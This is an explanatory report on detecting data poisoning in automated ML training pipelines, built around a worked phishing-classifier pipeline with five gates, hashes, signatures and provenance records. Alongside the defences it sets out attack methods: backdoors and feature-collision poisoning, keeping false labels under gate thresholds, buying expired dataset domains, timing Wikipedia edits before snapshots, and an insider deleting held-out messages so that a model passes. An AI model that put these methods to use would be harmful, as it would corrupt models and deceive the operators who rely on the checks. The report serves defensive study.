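# Automated Poisoning Detection in Machine-Learning Training Pipelines

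## What is data poisoning, and what does an automated training pipeline do?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that a machine-learning model behaves as an attacker wants. Because a model learns its behaviour from examples, anyone who supplies some of them can influence that behaviour without touching the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a program that learned to recognise computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes this taxonomy as AI 100-2, and the definitions below largely follow it.

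Many organisations now retrain their models through an automated pipeline, which is software that takes in new examples, trains a model on them, tests it and puts it into service with little human review. The pipeline can also take in poisoned examples and put a model trained on them into service.

### One model's path through the pipeline

A hypothetical mail provider runs a spam filter and collects a share of the messages that pass through its servers. Recipients label the messages by pressing "report spam" or moving them out of the junk folder. A program cleans the records and splits them into training, validation and test sets. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions fit the labels in the training set, and evaluation then measures the model on the test set, which it has not seen. If the score is good enough, usually compared with that of the current filter, the new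 model goes into a registry, which stores every trained version. A deployment service loads it from there. The provider monitors the live filter, collects more messages and repeats the process.

Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to such systems last reviewed in August 2024, describes much the same sequence. It also lists what can start a new run: a person's command, a schedule, new data, a drop in the model's performance, or a marked shift in the data. This kind of automatic retraining is called continuous training.

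The rest of the pipeline's automation comes from ordinary software engineering. In CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), a server builds and tests a program after each change and releases the versions that pass. In ordinary software, the code largely determines the product, and a reviewer can read a change line by line. A machine-learning team can ship a different product every night without changing its code, because the data changes. Google Cloud therefore extends the automated tests from code to data, data schemas (the declared fields and their allowed values) and trained models.

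In the guide's most automated design, reviewers approve a code change before it reaches the pre-production environment, and a person deploys the new version of the pipeline to production. The pipeline can then train models on fresh data and deploy them without human review. Under the guide's rules, the pipeline should stop so that someone can investigate if the incoming records break the schema, but it should retrain to capture the new pattern if their statistics have shifted markedly. This retraining rule makes sense for a spam filter, since spam changes all the time, but it also means that a poisoned batch (a set of new examples that arrives together from one source) could trigger the run that trains on it.

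Test results also differ, because a well-written software test passes or fails the same way each time, while a model's test score is an estimate. If a filter's true accuracy is 97% and the test set holds 2,000 messages, the standard error of the score is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 2,000), or about 0.4 percentage points, so any score from about 96.3% to 97.7% would be unremarkable. Retraining adds more variation, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are often random. Because of this noise, a gate (an automated check that decides whether a model may go on to the next stage) will block many sound models if it rejects every small drop in score. If it tolerates small drops, an attacker can cause one without the model being blocked.

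### Kinds of poisoning

An *availability attack* makes the model generally worse on ordinary inputs. One example is the 2008 attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores a message by the words it contains. The attacker sends spam stuffed with words from everyday correspondence. After training on these messages as spam, the filter treats the everyday words as signs of spam and starts to junk legitimate mail. Eventually, users switch it off. A cruder method is label flipping, in which the attacker submits examples with wrong labels, though Vassilev and colleagues note that this may require a large percentage of poisoned examples.

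In a *targeted attack*, the attacker tries to change the model's output on particular inputs, or on a narrow group of them, and leaves its other outputs alone. A fraudster who wants to get one phishing message past a spam filter might open a few hundred mail accounts, send near-copies of the message to them and mark each copy "not spam". The filter would treat other mail much as before. The target can also be a subpopulation, such as all messages that share certain features. The larger the subpopulation, the more poisoned examples the attacker needs.

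A *backdoor* is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern or phrase. In the first such attack, BadNets (2017), Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. For the spam filter, the trigger might be an odd phrase at the foot of a message. A backdoor works on any input the attacker can mark, whereas a targeted attack works on inputs the attacker picked beforehand and need not alter. Triggers can also look natural. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers in face recognition, and a particular sentence structure in text classifiers.

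*Clean-label poisoning* is a way of working that can serve any of these aims: the labels are correct, but the attacker has crafted the examples. It suits an attacker who has no say over labels, as when people submit files to a malware-sharing platform and antivirus signatures do the labelling. The SpamBayes attack comes close to it already, since a spam message full of everyday words really is spam. A more refined version is the feature collision, which Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe in detail. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to call one particular photograph of a bird, t, a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, b, and searches for an altered picture x that minimises

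‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the list of numbers (the features) that a pre-trained network computes from a picture. The first term pulls x towards the bird as the network represents it. The second keeps x close to the dog photograph pixel by pixel, and β sets the balance between the two. A human labeller sees a dog and labels it as one. With enough such pictures in the training set, the model tends to assign the whole neighbourhood of t in feature space to "dog", and t along with it. The method suits cases where the victim fine-tunes a public pre-trained network that the attacker can also download. Later tests found it brittle when the attacker did not know the victim's architecture and training settings.

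Papers differ in how they use these terms. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack "targeted" when it forces one chosen label, a definition that would include most backdoors in classifiers. This report uses "targeted" in the narrower sense given above.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe a poisoned classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without any trigger, that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a backdoor that forces the label y*, with M the model and T the operation that adds the trigger, the tester takes m inputs and computes

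attack success rate = (number of inputs x for which M(T(x)) = y*) / m

The inputs should be ones that a sound model would label differently, or the rate will be high without any attack.

The following invented figures show what the two numbers might be for the spam filter. The attack succeeds when a phishing message containing the trigger phrase reaches the inbox.

| Filter | Clean accuracy (10,000 ordinary messages) | Attack success rate (1,000 phishing messages with the trigger) |
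|---|---|---|
| Trained on sound data | 97.0% | 1% |
| After an availability attack | 82.0% | 1% |
| After a backdoor attack | 96.9% | 98% |

The second filter's failure is easy to notice. Vassilev and colleagues say that the usual performance metrics generally reveal availability attacks, because the drop in performance is large. The third filter gets ten more messages wrong than the first in a test of 10,000, which is less than the standard error of about 17 messages. The test contains no trigger phrases, so the score doesn't measure how the filter handles them. A few stray triggers in the test set would hardly help. If a share q of the test messages contains the phrase, a change in behaviour on those messages can move the overall score by at most q. For one message in 10,000, that is a hundredth of a percentage point. A targeted attack can escape notice for the same reason.

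The attacker faces a trade-off. Fendley and colleagues describe how the attack success rate rises with the poison rate (the share of the training data that the attacker has altered) and then tends to level off, while performance on clean inputs declines. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has good reason to alter only as much data as the attack needs.

Text written by a model is seldom simply correct or incorrect, so researchers replace both measures. They can score attack success between 0 and 1, for example by how insulting a summary is, and they use a quality measure suited to the task instead of clean accuracy.

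### Two attackers

NIST's taxonomy sorts attackers by whether they control the training data, labels, model parameters, source code, or inputs at the time of use, or can only query the finished model. For an automated pipeline, the most useful distinction is between people who can only contribute data and people who have access to the pipeline itself.

A contributor might be a mail user, someone who uploads malware samples, or the owner of a website that a crawler copies. Contributors choose examples and sometimes labels. They can often query the deployed model, and they can put a trigger into their own later inputs. They cannot alter the training code, the test set or a gate's threshold, and their data must pass the pipeline's checks. Becoming a contributor can be cheap. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker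 may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the content that the next download will fetch.

Someone with access to the pipeline has far more options. A dishonest engineer, or an outsider with stolen credentials, could change data after it has passed the checks, replace the test set, or swap one model for another in the registry. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that leaves the data clean and lowers the model's accuracy on chosen classes by manipulating only the randomness used during training. Fendley and colleagues therefore distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker alters only the data and the victim does the training, from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure and may also alter data. Inspecting the training data defends against contributors, but an attacker inside the pipeline may be able to switch the inspection off,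 so defending against one requires access controls, signatures and trustworthy records first.

InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning*, a 2026 trade-press overview, describes hospital insiders who slip mislabelled tumour images into routine data contributions, though it names no actual case. Such insiders would be contributors in the sense used here if they could only submit data, even though they are employees.

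### Incidents and experiments

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but they give three documented cases. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that updated itself from its conversations, and took it down in less than 24 hours because of what users had taught it. At about the same time, senders of malicious mail made several attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter with millions of messages. The third case concerns VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at the security company McAfee found that someone had used a code-rewriting tool to turn one ransomware file into many variants, all with the same compile time. The service classified even variants that would not run as members of the ransomware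 family.

All three systems updated continuously on material from outsiders. The attackers acted after the first release, counting on the next update, and needed only to contribute data. The accounts document what the attackers did better than what they achieved. For Gmail, the taxonomy reports attempts but doesn't measure how much the filter changed. None of the three cases involves a hidden trigger, but this is weak evidence that backdoors are rare in production, because a successful one leaves clean accuracy nearly unchanged and the operator may never learn of it.

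InfoQ's looser list of incidents adds three more chatbots and a campaign by an antisemitic group that uploaded mislabelled pictures so that Google's image search would return them. InfoQ does not establish that anyone altered training data in these cases, and a search engine can return a mislabelled picture without any model being retrained on it.

The experimental record is much larger and includes attacks on a commercial service. Goldblum and colleagues report that two research teams, using the methods MetaPoison and Witches' Brew, poisoned image classifiers trained through Google Cloud AutoML, whose inner workings customers cannot see. Fendley and colleagues found 65 papers on poisoning language models. In one of them, 100 to 500 politically slanted answers among the fine-tuning examples were enough to shift a model's leaning, even on subjects those answers did not cover. But many papers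 on data poisoning assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which lets the researchers check in advance that the poison works. A contributor to somebody else's pipeline will often have to guess what that procedure is.

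## Where in the pipeline do the checks go?

Suppose a security company maintains a classifier that separates phishing from legitimate mail. Each week, 20 client organisations send the company 1,000 messages apiece, labelled by their own staff. Every Sunday the company trains a new classifier from scratch on the 20,000 messages, so one dishonest client controls 5% of the training data. The clients are contributors in the sense used above, with no access to the pipeline.

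### What starts a run

The first starting event is a change to the code or configuration, which a server tests before anyone merges it. Google Cloud suggests testing that the training error falls from one iteration to the next, that the model can memorise a few sample records, and that no calculation returns an undefined number. These tests find broken code in minutes, but they don't check whether this week's messages are sound. After the merge, the pipeline retrains the model on the last accepted week of data, so that the code is the only deliberate difference between the new model and the old one. Gate thresholds are configuration too, and changing one needs the same review as changing the code, because setting a gate to allow a ten-point drop in accuracy in effect removes it.

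The second event is the arrival of a batch. In Google Cloud's *Build a pipeline for continuous model training*, a worked example for customers, inserting new data into the dataset can start a training run. This is convenient, but it lets whoever supplies the data decide when training happens. In the phishing pipeline, a new batch starts only the checks on that batch.

A timer starts everything else, including the training run on Sunday at 02:00 and an hourly check of the live classifier. A fall in performance or a shift in the data alerts an engineer but doesn't start a training run, because poisoned data can cause either change.

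How long a check may take depends largely on what starts the run. In *Characterizing and Predicting the Longest CI Builds in Machine Learning Projects*, Huang, da Costa and colleagues (2026) analysed 269,930 runs of test workflows that start after code changes, from 107 open-source projects on GitHub Actions, a CI service. The median run took about 3 minutes in projects that mainly use existing machine-learning libraries and 11 minutes in projects that build frameworks. The longest 18% of runs took at least 39 minutes each and accounted for 80% of total run time. Since 77 of the 107 projects build frameworks, these figures are a poor guide to how long a company lets a weekly retraining run take, but they do suggest how long developers tolerate waiting for a test result. In *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects*, Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues (2025) surveyed 155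 practitioners, and 69% of them considered short runs important. A poisoning check that needs several hours fits better in the Sunday run, when nobody is waiting for it.

### The five gates

A gate can have four outcomes. A *pass* lets the data or model continue. A *warning* lets it continue and notifies a person. *Quarantine* holds it until someone examines it. A *block* rejects it, which can mean discarding a batch, ending a run, or keeping the old classifier in service. The times below assume that one training run of the phishing classifier takes 30 minutes.

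| Gate | Material for the check | What else the check needs | Time | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data arrival | One raw batch and earlier batches from the same source | A schema, the source's signature | Under a minute | Pass, warn, quarantine or block the batch |
| Before training | All accepted batches together | Trusted examples or a reference model | Minutes to an hour | Pass, warn, quarantine messages or batches, block the run |
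| After training | The new model, its internals, its training data | Clean held-out dataset, reference model, sometimes extra trainings | Minutes to a night | Pass, warn, quarantine or block the model |
| Before release | The packaged model and its answers on recent mail | Hashes and results from the earlier gates | Minutes to a day | Pass, warn, quarantine or block the release |
| After deployment | Live messages, the model's answers, user reports | Figures from normal weeks, labels that arrive late | Continuous | Pass, warn, withdraw the model |

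Poison from a single source is most concentrated at arrival. If a dishonest client falsifies 50 labels, those labels make up 5% of its batch but only 0.25% of the pooled training set. Quarantining the batch at this point also removes only a twentieth of the run's data. The arrival gate's weakness is that it compares a client mainly with its own past, so a client that has falsified labels from its first week will look consistent.

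An attacker with ten client accounts could put five copies of one phishing message, labelled legitimate, into each of ten batches. Five odd messages in a batch of 1,000 are easy to overlook, but fifty near-copies from ten organisations stand out more, provided the check first excludes newsletters, which also reach many clients at once. This comparison is possible only on the pooled data, just before training. Holding back batches raises the share of every source that remains. With 16 batches left, one client supplies 6.25% of the training data, so the pipeline needs a minimum number of batches to train.

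If a check is meant to run before training, the pipeline must be configured so that training waits for it. GitHub Actions runs jobs in parallel unless the configuration makes one wait for another. In Huang and colleagues' sample workflow, data validation and model training both wait only for the set-up job, so training can finish before validation fails. Evaluation waits for both, so the failure would still block the model's release and waste only computing time. In a pipeline that keeps updating one model instead of retraining from scratch, the same configuration could leave the poisoned update in place for the following week.

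After training, the company can test the model by measuring its accuracy on a clean held-out dataset, searching its parameters and internal activity for signs of a backdoor, or comparing it with models trained without one of the batches. Leaving out each batch in turn requires 20 more training runs, which take ten hours on one machine or half an hour on twenty.

A test of accuracy needs a rule for close calls. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps*, describe a CI system for models in which a developer can write the condition

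n − o > 0.02 ± 0.01

where n is the accuracy of the new model and o that of the old one. A measured gain of more than 3 percentage points passes and a gain of less than 1 point fails. Anything in between is too close to decide at the chosen level of confidence, and the team settles beforehand whether the system accepts or rejects all such cases. A poisoning gate can use the same form to look for a loss instead of a gain, and quarantine gives it another way to handle the middle range, because a person can examine the model before anyone relies on it.

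A check before release can catch changes made after the model passed its earlier checks. The model may have spent days in the registry, where someone with access could swap it, or an engineer may have converted it to a smaller format. The company can also run the new classifier on a copy of yesterday's mail, without acting on the results, and count how often it disagrees with the current one. Renggli and colleagues' system supports the same measure. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so the sample can be very large. If the two classifiers disagree on 2% of 50,000 messages, an analyst has 1,000 messages to sort by sender and wording. A backdoor doesn't add to that count unless its trigger appears in the day's mail.

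Once the classifier is live, the attacker has to send the trigger to profit from the backdoor, so monitoring may well be the first check that has a triggered message to work on. However, nobody has labelled that message. If the classifier lets it through, the company depends on a recipient to notice and report it, perhaps days later, and some recipients may work for the dishonest client. A check at this stage can limit the damage by withdrawing the model, but only after the first victims have received their messages. Google Cloud recommends a canary deployment, in which the new model handles a small share of traffic before it takes over the rest. This exposes fewer people while the company monitors the model.

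### The phishing pipeline as a configuration

The following pseudocode puts the starting events and gates together. The thresholds are invented. Whatever triggers no rule passes.

```yaml
# 20 sources x 1,000 labelled messages a week

start:
  proposed_change:  unit tests, short training test      # minutes
  merged_change:    gate_2 -> train -> gate_3 -> gate_4   # last week's data
  new_batch:        gate_1                                # no training
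  sunday_02h00:     gate_2 -> train -> gate_3 -> gate_4   # this week's data
  every_hour:       gate_5

gate_1:  # data arrival
  inputs: new batch, its signature, last 8 batches from this source
  rules:
    - signature invalid                         -> block batch
    - any record breaks the schema              -> quarantine batch
    - phishing share > 10 points off average    -> quarantine batch

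gate_2:  # before training
  inputs: all accepted batches, reference model
  rules:
    - labels differ from reference on > 6%      -> quarantine batch
    - > 20 near-copies labelled legitimate
      that the reference calls phishing         -> quarantine messages
    - fewer than 16 batches left                -> block run

gate_3:  # after training
  inputs: new model, reference model, 10,000 clean held-out messages
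  rules:
    - accuracy drop > 1.0 point                 -> block model
    - accuracy drop 0.5 to 1.0 point            -> quarantine model
    - drop > 3 points in any message group      -> quarantine model
    - backdoor scan above its limit             -> quarantine model

gate_4:  # before release
  inputs: packaged model, results of gates 1-3, one day of live mail
  rules:
    - hash differs from the tested model        -> block release
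    - any earlier result is missing             -> block release
    - disagrees with current model on > 2%      -> quarantine model

gate_5:  # after deployment
  inputs: live messages, model's answers, user reports
  rules:
    - phishing share moves > 1 point in a day   -> warn
    - missed-phishing reports > 3x normal       -> withdraw model

record:  # saved with every attempt, passed or failed
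  code commit, library versions, batch hashes, quarantine list,
  model hash, reference model, held-out dataset version,
  thresholds, random seed, attempt number
```

Suppose a dishonest client relabels 50 phishing messages as legitimate in a batch of 1,000. This lowers the batch's phishing share by 5 percentage points, which is within the 10-point limit, so the batch passes the first gate. At the second gate, the pipeline compares the batch's labels with the predictions of a reference model, an earlier model that the company believes is sound. If that model is right 97% of the time, it will disagree with about 28 of the 950 correct labels and 49 of the 50 false ones. That is 7.7% of the batch, so the gate quarantines it. With only 20 false labels, the disagreement would be about 4.9%, and the batch would pass into training. Those 20 labels would barely change the trained model's overall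 accuracy, but they might be enough to get one particular phishing message through.

### Recording data, code, model and thresholds together

Suppose the third gate blocks Sunday's model for a drop of 1.2 points. On Monday an engineer runs the pipeline again and the model passes. Overnight a missing batch had arrived, a colleague had merged a change to the text-cleaning code, and someone had raised the limit to 1.5 points. The engineer can find out which change let the model pass by restoring Sunday's run and applying the changes one at a time, but only if the company recorded all three.

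In Google Cloud's guide, the pipeline keeps such a record for each run. It contains the versions of the pipeline and its components, the parameters, pointers to the prepared data and to the previous model, and the evaluation scores. The record includes a threshold written into the code only through the code version, and it may not include one that an operator changes in a dashboard. The held-out dataset also needs a version number and a count of its uses, because Renggli and colleagues point out that a test set supports fewer reliable conclusions the more often a team reuses it.

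Even with a complete record, an engineer may not be able to reproduce a model exactly, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time and the resulting small differences grow during training. The engineer can repeat the training with several random seeds to see whether the drop persists.

Repeating a run until it passes makes a poisoned model more likely to get through. Suppose a gate would catch a certain kind of poisoned model in 80% of trainings. With three independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Repeats are easy to overlook in GitHub Actions because, as Huang and colleagues explain, a repeated run keeps its old identifier, and the start and finish times of the latest attempt replace the earlier ones. They removed 13,334 such runs, 4.7% of the total, from their data. Most repeats are probably legitimate, since ordinary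 software tests sometimes fail at random, but a poisoning gate should keep the result of every attempt.

### What vendors recommend

Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives its customers similar guidance in *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*. Before training, AWS recommends using trusted sources, recording who changed the data and when, and checking for outliers, wrong labels and shifts in the data. After training, it recommends comparing the new model with earlier ones on the same test data and looking for drops in performance, both overall and in particular areas. Customers should also keep versions of both data and models, and be ready to return to an earlier model. AWS also recommends encryption, scans of third-party software, and alerts for unusual outputs once the model is in use.

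This is a sound list of places to put checks. It helps much less with deciding what each check should do, because AWS gives no thresholds and no evidence, such as detection rates, that its advice works. AWS says that alerts for unusual outputs can reveal subtle poisoning that ordinary tests miss, but cites no experiment. Comparing test scores would not have distinguished the backdoored spam filter described earlier from one without a backdoor.

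*Automating machine learning security checks using CI/CD* (Gul, 2025), a tutorial from CircleCI, a company that sells a CI service, lists data poisoning first among the threats, but none of the three jobs it builds is a test for poisoning. The first searches the project's files for passwords and access keys. The second compares the installed software packages with a database of known vulnerabilities. The third retrains the model and checks the model file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

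None of these jobs tests whether the training examples are poisoned. Gul writes that the hash job will fail if the code, data or environment has changed the model, but the training script computes the expected hash from the new model file, and the next script compares it with a hash of that same file. The two match even if the data was poisoned, unless something alters the file between the two scripts. The company could repair the job by storing the expected hash where the training script cannot overwrite it, but the job would then fail every Sunday in the phishing pipeline, because unpoisoned new messages also change the model. A stored hash is useful at the fourth gate, where the packaged model should be identical to the one the company tested.

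In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious design, which assigns security work to every phase of the pipeline and defines eight roles for the people who do it. Their case study is a pedestrian-detection system. They also argue that each deployment needs controls suited to its own threats, so a phishing classifier's configuration would not transfer unchanged to a car.

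### What teams actually run

There is little evidence on what projects do in practice, even for ordinary testing. Huang and colleagues found 2,705 projects on a curated list of machine-learning projects that were active in 2025. Only 454 of them, about one in six, had a GitHub Actions workflow that tested code after a change. Some of the others surely use a different continuous integration (CI) service. In an earlier count cited by Bernardo and colleagues, Rzig and colleagues (2022) found that 37% of 4,031 projects used a CI service. Both counts cover public repositories, but most pipelines that retrain commercial classifiers are private.

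Studies that ask people about attacks on machine learning tend to be small. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a cybersecurity conference and a university's alumni network. Respondents with training or work experience in security were more concerned about such attacks, but concern was not higher among those with a background in machine learning. A sample of 12 is weak evidence, though the result agrees with earlier interviews at 28 organisations, in which Kumar and colleagues found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure these systems.

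The larger surveys cover AI security in general. Two UK government departments, DSIT and the Home Office, collected answers from businesses between August and December 2025 for their *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*. A summary on a business-advice site, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, reports that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that 24% of those had security measures for its risks. A third had no plans for any, according to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy. The World Economic Forum reports that the share of organisations that assess the security of their AI tools rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. A company that trains no models can still count as having security measures or assessing its AI tools if it vets a chatbot it has bought.

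In a survey of 3,001 security managers in the United States and the United Kingdom, 26% said their organisations had been victims of data poisoning, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025). ISMS.online, which sells a compliance platform, paid for the survey. The figure is hard to reconcile with the handful of documented incidents, unless companies keep most cases quiet or many respondents counted any bad data as poisoning. It also doesn't show how many of those organisations had a check that could have caught the attack.

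## What can hashes, signatures and provenance records rule out?

Some checks in a training pipeline use no statistics and only test whether a file matches a record of the approved version. They detect changes an attacker makes to the data between approval and training, but not earlier poisoning.

### Hashes, signatures and records

The file fingerprints mentioned earlier are cryptographic hashes. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, and changing a single label in a batch of 1,000 messages gives a completely different number. An attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ random attempts to find another file with the same hash as a given one. A dishonest client might try to create two files with the same hash, get the innocent one approved and then deliver the poisoned one. That is easier, but it still takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer can make.

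A hash doesn't help if the attacker can replace the stored hash along with the file. A digital signature deals with this. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash, but only someone with the private key can produce a new signature. A certificate from an organisation that both sides trust links the public key to a name.

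A provenance record describes one step in making a dataset or model. It lists the hashes of the step's inputs and output and the version of the code used, and whoever ran the step signs it. Because the output of one step is an input to the next, the records form a chain from a model back to the original batches.

### One batch from approval to training

In the phishing pipeline, a client's batch could travel as follows:

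1. The client puts its 1,000 messages and their labels into one file and signs the file's hash.
2. When the file arrives, the pipeline recomputes the hash and checks the signature against the public key that the client registered when it joined.
3. The arrival gate runs its other checks. If the batch passes, the gate signs an approval record containing the hash and moves the file to storage where nobody can overwrite it.
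4. On Sunday the pipeline compares every batch with its approval record, cleans the text and merges the batches. Removing even one space changes a hash, so the pipeline signs a new record that links the input hashes and the cleaning code to the hash of the merged file.
5. The training job recomputes the hash of the merged file and starts only if it matches. Afterwards it signs a record that links the model to the data, code and settings.

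If someone gets around the storage protection on Saturday and relabels 50 phishing messages as legitimate, the comparison in step 4 fails and the run stops. But if the client relabels the same messages before step 1, every hash and signature is valid. A pass therefore proves that this is the data the company approved and that a particular key signed it. It does not prove that the data was harmless, or even that the client signed the batch, because someone who stole the client's private key could have signed it.

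The protection also depends on what the hash covers and when it is checked. If the client hashed only the messages, someone could change the labels without failing the check. A training job that verifies a file and then reads it again from shared storage may read a version that was changed after the check.

### Microsoft's VAMP proposal

Stokes, England and Kane of Microsoft describe a complete system of this kind, called VAMP, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. They base it on AMP, an earlier system for authenticating images, video and audio. Each dataset, piece of software and model has a manifest, a signed file containing the object's hashes and pointers to the manifests of whatever went into it. For example, a fine-tuned model's manifest points to that of the pre-trained model. Test sets can also have manifests. The trainer verifies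 the data and software before training, and the user verifies the model before relying on it.

VAMP can also verify data during training. Deep-learning software reads examples in small groups, so the manifest can hold a separate hash for each group. But teams usually try several group sizes, and each size needs its own set of hashes. VAMP writes every manifest, or its hash, to an append-only ledger, where users can add entries but not remove them. The ledger preserves the order in which manifests arrived, whereas a signature alone may carry a false date if the signer set back the clock.

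Stokes and colleagues built VAMP as a web service but report no experiment with poisoned data. They contrast it with statistical detection, which produces both false alarms and misses. The contrast is fair for changes made after signing, where comparing hashes is practically free of error. But if a contributor poisoned a dataset before the manifest was created, VAMP would authenticate it like any other.

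### Web data that changes after publication

Hashes are most clearly useful for datasets that consist of links, which an attacker can poison by buying linked domains that have expired. Publishers of large image collections often use links because of cost, privacy or copyright. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million images each, for $60.

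"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" tested whether poisoning a very small share of a dataset would be enough to change a model's behavior. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen picture in 60% of cases. They also bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any poisoned data. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

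Carlini and colleagues propose that the publisher release a SHA-256 hash of each picture, so that the download program can discard any picture that no longer matches. This stops attacks that replace a picture after its hash is recorded, but it also discards many harmless pictures. The researchers measured this loss on Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they still had the original files from 2018. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. Enforcing the hashes would therefore discard 62% of the pictures still available. Most of these were probably harmless, because website owners often resize or re-encode pictures. The researchers also searched the dataset's larger domains for any that had both altered pictures and a new owner. They found one suspicious domain, which was serving advertisements.

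Checking with a perceptual hash, which gives similar pictures similar values, would keep more of the data, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that has the expected hash.

Hashes don't help when the data was poisoned before it was collected. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can make a malicious edit shortly before the copying program reaches the page. Moderators may revert the edit within minutes, but the snapshot keeps it, and every later copy of the snapshot matches its hash. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, though they expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower.

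The proposed defence is to wait before using new data. If Wikipedia held each snapshot back for a day and applied trusted moderators' corrections, it would remove about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% if it waited five minutes. The phishing company could wait a few days before training on a batch to give clients time to correct their labels, but its classifier would then be trained on slightly older mail.

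### What has changed since 2023

After the researchers contacted the publishers, six of the ten datasets added hashes of the pictures. The researchers also added a verification option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes. Published hashes also help only if the download software checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig, two older face datasets, already had hashes, but only one of the six popular download scripts the researchers examined for each dataset checked them.

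The US National Security Agency (NSA) recommended this remedy in *AI Data Security* (May 2025), written with CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise publishers to attach hashes to all the raw data they link to, and users to discard any data that fails the hash check. They also advise organisations to sign the original data, and anyone who changes it to sign the new version. They recommend recording changes in an append-only ledger so that nobody can alter the data undetected. If the database fails verification at the start of a training run, they advise the operator to abort the run and audit the whole database.

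Data crawled from the open web has no approved original to hash. For such data, the NSA and its partners suggest in their guidance trusting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, and they advise organisations that cannot vet the data not to use it for now. They also ask dataset publishers to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contains nothing malicious. This is less convincing, because a signature can show who made that promise, but the publisher still needs some other way to find poisoned data. The NSA and its partners also treat abrupt changes in a model's behaviour as a likely sign of attack and gradual ones as ordinary drift. That rule would miss an attacker who adds a few false labels each week, and a backdoor may cause no visible change.

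Signing has advanced further for finished models than for datasets. Google (2023) proposed adopting Sigstore, a signing service, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard for recording how a product was built, from ordinary software. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a model-signing tool, which Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues presented in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025). According to OpenSSF, it handles models of any format or size, and teams can sign with Sigstore, their own keys or self-signed certificates. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the person verifying a model to specify the expected signer's identity. Without that requirement, a stranger's valid signature on a substituted model would also pass.

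Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes verification as confirming that a model is exactly what its creators intended. This is true of the file but not necessarily of the model's behavior, because a team that unknowingly trained on poisoned data would still sign the backdoored model. Sharif notes in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that Sigstore's model signatures don't cover the provenance of training data. Others are working on this problem. The SciPy conference talk *From Model to Trust* (2025) extended the OpenSSF method to datasets, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) aims to make machine-learning metadata records tamper-proof.

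HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the OpenSSF project, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue is adopting the format. This does not show how many of the catalogue's users verify the signatures.

### Protecting the gates

Someone who can edit what the gates rely on, such as the stored hashes, the thresholds or the held-out data, can make any model pass.

Suppose the reference model misclassifies 300 of the 10,000 held-out messages and the new model misclassifies 440. Accuracy has fallen from 97.0% to 95.6%, so the gate blocks the new model. If an insider deletes 150 messages that only the new model gets wrong, the reference model scores 97.0% on the remaining 9,850 and the new model scores 97.1%. The new model now looks slightly better, even though the insider hasn't changed the gate's code or threshold.

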